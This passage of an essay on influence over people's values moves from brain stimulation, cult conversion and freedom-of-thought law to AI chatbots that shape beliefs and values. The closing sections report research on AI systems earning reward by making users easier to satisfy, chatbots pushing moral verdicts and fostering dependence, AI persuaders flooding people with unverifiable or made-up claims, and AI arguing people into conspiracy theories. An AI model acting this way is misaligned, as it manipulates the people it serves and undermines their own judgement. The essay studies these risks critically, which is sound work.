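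His prior approval was better informed than most converts' can be, since he had already been through the mania. He was also choosing between two bad options, like a detainee who joins a deradicalization class to get home sooner. But this man was in bed because of an illness, and nobody was using his suffering to get him to agree, whereas officials decide what happens to a detainee who refuses.

The doctors could also turn the current down again later and ask whether he still wanted it. Kathy Crampton's parents could not consult the daughter they remembered. Meier and D'Sa want doctors to routinely ask patients about future treatment both with the stimulator on and with it off. In their invented example, Ruth has bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. She is competent either way, but she refuses a difficult operation with the device on and accepts it with the device off.

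If a patient gives the same answer with the stimulator on and off, Meier and D'Sa would treat that answer as unaffected by the stimulation. This is reasonable in practice, though scarring and other lasting changes could affect both answers. If the answers differ, doctors can't assume that the patient's real self is the unstimulated one. Meier and D'Sa also imagine a patient, Margaret, whose epilepsy prevents her from weighing a complicated decision unless her stimulator is on.

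### Do direct means wrong people?

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014) that the law should protect people's minds as well as their bodies. Their proposed right to mental self-determination would include freedom from mental manipulation, according to Douglas and Forsberg (2021). Bublitz and Merkel are especially concerned about direct interventions, such as drugs or electrical currents, which change a person's mind without passing through her understanding. She can weigh an argument and reject it, but they think a direct intervention leaves her with less control over the result, and that the result reflects less of who she is.

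The philosopher Neil Levy replies that an intervention should be judged by how it affects the person's thinking, because the means are morally irrelevant in themselves. He calls this the parity principle. If a pill left someone better able to reason and a speech left her confused, he would prefer the pill. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* gives his view some support, because stimulation could weaken a compulsion that stops a patient from reflecting, or strengthen a desire she approves of but rarely acts on. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the principle that relies on the claim that notebooks and electronic devices can literally be parts of a person's mind, and substantially changes another version.

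Patrick's questions and the Unification Church's lies to David Molko both influenced people indirectly, through what they saw and heard. If indirect influence were always acceptable, neither would have wronged anyone by changing his beliefs. Levy is right that we shouldn't judge a new device more harshly than an old method that does as much damage. Bublitz and Merkel can agree, since their view that direct interventions are wrong doesn't commit them to accepting every indirect one.

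But their worry about control fits the history well. Susan Jungclaus Peterson put her fingers in her ears. William Eilers pretended to agree and then jumped out of the car. Most guests at the Unification Church's workshops heard the lectures and did not join. All these people could resist because the persuaders had to get them to accept something. If Eilers's captors had had a device that changed convictions, pretending to agree would not have protected him.

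A direct intervention on the brain deserves more suspicion when the person has not agreed to it. Its directness matters much less when she has asked for it, knows what it is likely to do and can have it stopped. For example, someone who takes a drug to quiet a craving she hates is choosing to bypass her own deliberation, which has already failed many times to control the craving.

Direct methods also differ in how easily a patient can stop them. Leentjens and colleagues point out that she can stop taking pills at once and can ignore a therapist's advice, but depends largely on the doctor to adjust an implanted stimulator. She can interrupt a session with a magnetic coil at any moment, so she has more control over stopping than Molko had at his recruiters' farm.

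Judging an intervention only by its effect on a person's thinking also leaves out whether she agreed to it. Suppose a man secretly puts a drug in his wife's coffee that makes her more patient without impairing her reasoning. She still has a serious complaint. Levy could say that secretly persuading her would also be wrong. Perhaps it would, but then the objection is to the secrecy, not the effect. In a book on the subject, Douglas argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, much like their right against interference with their bodies. He argues for this right from cases of apparently wrongful influence and, separately, from the idea that people own themselves.

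Such a right would fill a gap. Doctors need consent to treat a patient, but lawyers usually explain this requirement as protection for her body. If someone weakened her faith with a coil held near her head, a court that considered only her body might find only trivial contact and overlook most of her loss.

### People who ask to be changed

Consent does not remove every worry, because people can ask for a change under pressure from others. "Conversion therapy" usually means an attempt to make a gay person heterosexual. Existing methods don't work and can do severe harm. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu (2014), in *Brave New Love*, warn that research on the biology of love and sexuality might one day produce methods that do work. They call for legal safeguards to protect children, but argue that in rare cases adults might permissibly choose to use such methods under strict conditions. They warn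 in their subtitle of the "bio-oppression" of sexual minorities, but Delmas (2014), replying in *Three Harms of "Conversion" Therapy*, describes the article as a defence of permitting such treatment within limits.

A treatment that changed sexual orientation would raise many of the same questions, although an orientation is not itself a value. Imagine a gay man of 30 whose church condemns gay relationships and whose family will cut him off if he has one. He asks for the treatment and it works. At 40 he has a wife and children and is thankful. He approved of the treatment both before and after it, and he had both the knowledge and the capacity that Delgado thought deceived recruits lacked. Yet he might never have asked for it if his family had accepted him. We can't tell from his gratitude at 40, because he now loves people he would not otherwise have met.

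When a man seeks treatment to change his sexual orientation, it helps to ask whether he would still want it if nobody punished him for staying as he was. If he wouldn't, his family and church have pushed him into it, and the doctor is helping them. If he would, because he sincerely holds his church's teaching, the case is harder. His religious values are as much his own as his orientation, and other people's approval of one does not show that he should give up the other.

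Refusing to treat him would leave him under the same pressure. Bradfield (2021) therefore says in *Sexual identity or religious freedom* that we would have to examine both his circumstances and his society before deciding whether a safe treatment was ever permissible. *Expanding the Romantic Circle* warns that such technology could also affect others, by shrinking queer populations and leaving those who remained more isolated. One man's treatment would hardly matter to other queer people, but if thousands had it, the next person to refuse might face more pressure than this man did.

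Opponents also need an argument that does not depend on the treatment being painful. In *Born this way?*, Vierra and Earp (2015) agree with President Obama's call to ban conversion therapy for minors, which his administration based on the psychological harm it causes. But they warn that an effective high-tech version could undermine gay rights. If the treatment caused no distress, the objection about harm would be much weaker, though the objection that nobody should have to change to keep their family would remain.

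### Making people more moral

Two philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, defend changing people's moral dispositions on purpose. They set out the case in a 2008 article and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so most people care mainly about those close to them and about the near future.
2. Technology now lets a few people kill millions, and lets millions of people together damage the climate.
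3. Moral education has improved people too slowly to deal with these dangers.
4. Altruism and a sense of fairness have a partly biological basis, which science might learn to strengthen.
5. So we should look for safe biomedical ways of strengthening them, to use alongside education.

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone developed it, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it.

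The British philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that such treatment would threaten the "freedom to fall". He thought doing right has little merit if a person could not have done wrong, and that we should improve people's reasoning instead of their feelings. Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind woman who could never bring herself to torture someone is not less free than a cruel one. This is a good reply to Harris's general point, but it does not show that other people may make her kind without asking her.

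Another difficulty is that nobody has found a treatment that simply makes people better. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, once looked promising because some experiments linked it to trust. But in 2011 the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made men favour their own group over outsiders. If they are right, oxytocin could strengthen the partiality that worries Persson and Savulescu.

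Even with a better drug, compulsory use would face Bayle's objection to forced conversion, since every government would be sure of its own idea of goodness. Officials in Xinjiang, for example, said they were curing people of dangerous attitudes. Persson and Savulescu can fairly say that altruism and fairness are much less sectarian than any creed, but governments would still have to decide how much altruism is enough and whom it should cover.

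The case for voluntary treatment is much stronger. A man who hates his own violent temper already wants to have gentler feelings, so a drug that calmed him would help him live by values he holds. The case becomes doubtful again when a prisoner's release depends on accepting treatment. Some legal systems already make parole conditional on taking drugs that reduce the sex drive. Like the detainee, an offender who accepts such a drug is choosing between treatment and prison, though the authorities can at least state their aim as preventing further crimes, without trying to change his beliefs.

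### Freedom of thought in law

The main legal protection for beliefs is Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966. It forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. States may restrict how people act on a belief when, for example, public safety requires it, but may not restrict the freedom to hold one, even in an emergency. So a government could not justify forcibly changing someone's beliefs by arguing that the change would prevent an attack.

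Because the right is absolute, courts need to know which influences it covers. If it covered every attempt to change a mind, missionaries and advertisers would violate it every day. The European Court of Human Rights faced a version of this problem in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Minos Kokkinakis and his wife, both Jehovah's Witnesses, had visited a woman in Crete and talked to her about religion. Her husband, a cantor at the local Orthodox church, told the police, and Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis of proselytism.

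By six votes to three, the European court held that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion. It accepted that a state may act against improper proselytism, such as offering material advantages to win converts, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had not shown that Kokkinakis did any of this. The European court did not explain what it meant by brainwashing, because the case did not require it.

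In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights let Greece punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. Even if an officer says the same things to both, an airman may find it harder than a civilian to walk away, because the officer is his superior. A prisoner may have the same difficulty with the official who writes his report.

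In an October 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them and from having them impermissibly altered. He also proposed that states should create conditions in which people can think freely. To tell permissible from impermissible influence, he suggested considering consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. These factors would count against Molko's recruiters, who concealed who they were, and Eilers's captors, who held him without his consent. One can also apply them to a device that acts on the brain without deciding whether the beliefs it produces are true.

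In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or act on the nervous system. It calls for consent and for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it advises against using such devices on children for non-medical purposes. The recommendation does not bind states, so its effect will depend on the laws they pass.

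Some scholars want to add "neurorights" to the existing human rights. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*, advises first finding out how much protection human rights law already gives. The deprogramming cases partly support this caution, because courts could usually decide them by asking whether there had been confinement or fraud. But the rules against confinement and fraud cover influence on the mind only when it comes with some other wrong. An employer who openly required staff to wear a painless device that made them more loyal would neither confine them nor lie to them. The staff would have to rely on the right to freedom of thought for the protection that ordinary law gave Eilers.

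### Speed, reversal and manufactured approval

A successful brain intervention might work much faster than recruitment. The magnetic pulses in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments took 40 seconds. Slow methods, such as the pressure on the German woman in Lofland and Stark's study, give people time to notice what is happening, consult a friend and go home. A doctor could give a patient some of that time by starting with a weak dose and waiting before increasing it, but a captor would have no reason to.

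Some brain interventions are also easier to undo than a conversion, though it is easy to exaggerate this advantage. *No going back?* (Pugh 2019) defends the claim that deep brain stimulation is reversible but distinguishes different senses of "reversible". According to Meier and D'Sa, switching off the current removes most of its effects within hours, but not the scars. It also does not undo consequences such as debts a patient ran up while manic or his wife leaving him.

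The option to reverse a change protects a person only if someone uses it. Someone whose values have changed may see no reason to go back, and the longer she has lived by the new ones, the more she would lose by doing so. She could agree beforehand to a trial period, after which a doctor who doesn't work for the people who wanted the change would switch the device off and ask her what she thinks. She would know what she had done and felt during the trial and could decide to continue, so her earlier values would not automatically prevail. If her employer or the state controlled the switch, they could keep changing her until they got the answer they wanted.

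The most troubling possibility is that a device could directly make a patient approve of the change it caused. Recruiters and deprogrammers had to persuade people that the change was good, and they often failed. Brain stimulation that made a patient pleased with everything would also make him pleased with the stimulation. Mania can already come close to this, since someone who feels wonderful may see nothing wrong with his condition.

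In the invented example of 200 changed people, one person's approval was very weak evidence that her change was good. If a device made all 200 approve, their approval would be no evidence at all, and nobody would report regret, which was the more informative answer. Doctors would have to rely on what a patient had said before the treatment and on facts that others could check, such as whether he was still paying his rent.

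## What do the precedents imply for AI systems that influence values?

A chatbot needs no coil or electrode. It works through words, as recruiters and exit counsellors do, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to one every week. Ammann's test of whether a person can still slow, stop or redirect a change belongs to a longer argument about such systems, which she sets out in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. It has three premises:

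1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can steer how people's values change, and will get better at it.

Ammann concludes that designers of AI systems must avoid both changing people's values illegitimately and preventing legitimate changes. The history of conversion supports the argument's first premise, that people's values can change. Anyone who objects to the cult that drugged Elsa into loving jazz already accepts the second, that some changes of values are illegitimate. The third premise, that AI systems can change people's values, is a factual claim, and most of the evidence for it so far concerns beliefs rather than values.

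### Led to jazz by a recommender

Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, falls somewhere between Daniel and Elsa. Finley has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender system, the software that chooses what a video site shows next, keeps offering videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books about it.

Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley was not looking for anything, the software serves the company's profits, and such sites can encourage compulsive watching. But nobody used anything like the cult's methods, and probably nobody induced the change. The company wanted Finley to keep watching and would have been just as happy with an obsession with chess, whereas the Unification Church's recruiters wanted one particular result. A company can still be at fault for a side effect that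 it knows about and profits from.

Ammann expects stronger systems to do more harm. A firm can predict its customers better by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. An AI assistant that orders someone's dinner could get more orders right by narrowing his taste to burgers and fries, even if nobody intended it. This is uncertain, because most recommenders only pick what a user is most likely to click on now, and clickbait may make the user less predictable later. Ammann accepts that much of the pressure comes from the business around the software. A system trained to keep people engaged for months would be more worrying, because it could score better by changing what they want.

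The second danger, which is easier to overlook, is that an AI system can keep people from discovering that they would value something else. George asks his assistant to suggest a new hobby, and it matches its suggestions to what he already likes, so he never tries one he might have come to love. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people who turn a value into a score start to notice only what the score measures. A student who works for her grade average may lose sight of her curiosity. Similarly, someone reading job applications may realize halfway through that she has been looking for the wrong qualities, but if software ranks the applicants by her first list, she has no chance to find out.

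Friends and bookshops also limit what we come across, so this harm seems serious mainly if George gets most of his suggestions from one system. Designers can't avoid it just by pushing him towards new things, since that brings back the first danger.

### Which version of a person should a system serve?

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of preference beyond ordinary likes and dislikes. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, much like Frankfurt's idea of wanting to want something. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences are formed. For example, a woman might be glad to become a vegetarian after reading about farms, but object if her shopping app caused the change by hiding the meat without telling her.

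A person's preferences about how her values change are useful because she can have them before she can judge the result. They let her give a kind of prior approval without knowing what her new life would be like. But these preferences can change too. A recruit who at first wants to weigh everything herself may come to want her leader to decide what she believes.

Franklin and colleagues cite the European Union's draft AI law, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm. The final law of 2024 added deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the ban still applies only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A judge would therefore have to decide what counts as harm, which is also the difficulty with the French law on psychological subjection.

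Developers of AI systems usually assume that a user's preferences stay fixed while the system serves her. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues explained that if her preferences can change, a system rewarded for satisfying her can earn the reward by making her easier to satisfy. They compared eight other goals that developers might set, and found that each one either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious.

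Suppose an AI assistant serves a student who cares about her degree and her parents, but who is later drawn to a commune like the Love Family. If the assistant's goal is to serve her original values, it should work against her conversion. If its goal is to serve her later values, it could succeed by getting her to want whatever is easiest to provide. Carroll and others suggested using the values she would have had without the system's influence. That protects her from manipulation, but it gives the assistant no credit for helping her discover something she had good reason to love, and nobody can observe what those values would have been.

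*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. It proposes that they instead follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. This seems more promising, because the deprogramming cases gave clearer answers about conduct than about which self was the real one. If the student converts on her own, her assistant should help her live as she now wants to, but it should not hide her mother's messages to bring about a conversion. Agreeing on the standards would be hard, though, since a church and a parents' organization would probably write different ones.

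### Moral verdicts on request

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had a version of Claude rate the conversations for three risks: that a user would form false beliefs, hand her moral judgements over to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that depend on her values.

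Severe cases of each risk were found in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Typically, a user repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong or her partner was manipulating her. The chatbot called him toxic or told her to leave, and she seldom argued. These rates are approximate. Over 95 per cent of the automatic ratings were within one step of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

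Finding that a conversation risks distorting a user's values also doesn't show that it did so. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They found no case of a distorted value judgement, but they note that this doesn't show there were none, because someone may notice the distortion only years later or never tell the chatbot.

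Another reason for caution is that their definition counts a value judgement as distorted if it is untrue to the user's own values. If a chatbot had completely changed a user's values, her new judgements would be true to them and would not count as distorted. The method is therefore better suited to finding people who go against their values than people who have acquired new ones.

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave better ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave worse ratings to conversations that led to distorted actions or value judgements, but the researchers had often identified those conversations by the users' regret. A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings is judging success by later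 approval, and may reward the chatbot for misleading people in ways they enjoy.

It is unclear how strongly training does this. Sharma and colleagues tested software that scores possible answers during training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not make this behaviour much more or less common.

### More persuasive than champion debaters

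Chatbots can also change minds when somebody instructs them to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Control participants chatted about a non-political topic.

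The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed this gap, but it disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed.

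The most likely explanation is the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Someone who hears more than two factual claims a minute can weigh only a few of them, which complicates the view that influence through words leaves people in control because they can weigh what they hear. They can still refuse to be persuaded, but their refusal depends less on the quality of the evidence than it should.

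The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Withholding this was reasonable in an experiment they had agreed to join, but a campaign that withheld it from voters would share a fault with the recruiters who hid the Unification Church's name.

### A voluntary counterpart to deprogramming

The same ability can help people give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI system given those reasons then argued against the theory. In two experiments with 2,193 people in total, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100 in one and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the other. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs.

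These participants could close the window, whereas Ted Patrick's captives had to renounce their group before they could go home. Most participants still believed their theory at the end. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, about one in six in the first experiment and just under one in four in the second finished below it.

Costello and colleagues also varied the conversation to find out why it worked. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. When they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, confidence fell by 9.1 points, not reliably different from the 10.9 in the standard version. The experiment could reliably have detected only a loss of more than half the effect, so openness may have made the AI less persuasive, but it plainly didn't stop the AI from changing minds. Recruiters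 and exit counsellors who hide their purpose often do so because they expect honesty to fail, and this result weakens that justification.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, when the AI had few facts to offer. Belief in the theories people had described fell by about 7 points more than in a control group. In the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no effect on support for political violence, which was already very low in every group. We can therefore learn little from this result about people who do support violence, and success with conspiracy theories does not prove that AI could deradicalize anyone.

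Conversations with an AI can also win people over to conspiracy theories, so a voluntary conversation does not by itself lead people to the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people who were unsure about a theory to an AI that argued for it or one that argued against it. Afterwards they told participants about any deception and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims, steps that few deprogrammers or recruiters have ever taken.

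### Beliefs, actions and values

None of these experiments shows that anyone's central values changed. A woman may start to support a housing policy because she learns that it lowers rents, which she already cared about. Someone who stops believing that the government staged a shooting has changed her mind about a fact. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, compared with 7 pence more for those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Most participants presumably cared about children beforehand, so the larger donations don't show that their values changed.

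The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

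Reduced belief in conspiracy theories may last longer. According to *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), the original version of the debunking experiment still had an effect after two months. The evidence from the two shootings is mixed. People who had discussed the attempt on Trump were less inclined to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt two months later. Those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later attack on a church, although they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

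Schein would probably have expected the fading, because after a single conversation nobody is there to confirm the new opinion. But a chatbot that someone uses every day could keep confirming it. Repeated conversations would be the closest equivalent to living with a group, and Hackenburg and colleagues list them among the things researchers still need to test.

### How far does the comparison with cults hold?

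Some readers of Ammann's argument think Elsa's cult is a misleading example, because cults are bad at keeping people and because most of us absorb the values of a new workplace or circle of friends without anyone finding it sinister. Cults' poor retention is a good reason not to expect chatbots to convert whole populations, since even the Unification Church kept only 4 or 5 per cent of Barker's workshop guests for two years. But it doesn't make what happened to Elsa acceptable. The comparison with workplaces and friends is a fair warning against treating every influence as an attack, though new friends, unlike a chatbot trained to hold our attention, seldom study which remarks will keep us talking.

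A recruiter could befriend only a few people at a time, but a chatbot can talk with so many that even a method that fails with nearly everyone can affect a lot of people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they measured, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of false beliefs.

Recruiters also relied on separating newcomers from their old friends, whereas a chatbot usually reaches people at home, where their families can contradict it. This should weaken its influence, but some users are already isolated. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the person's other support had collapsed. Some users dismissed therapy or family as useless and became distressed about message limits.

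Most users easily pass Ammann's test because they can stop whenever they like, without having to get past guards or desert companions. For the minority who are dependent, stopping may be about as hard as leaving a group that has become their whole social life. The freedom to stop also gives little protection to someone who doesn't realize that anyone is influencing her.

The cult comparison may also understate the danger in one respect. New religious movements competed with one another and with the established churches, and their recruiters could lose their faith and leave. A company can change what its chatbot says to all its users at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. The influences may partly cancel out if people use many systems with different outlooks. But if nearly everyone consults the same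 one, even a very small push in each conversation could shift a whole society's values, and few people outside its influence would remain to notice the change.
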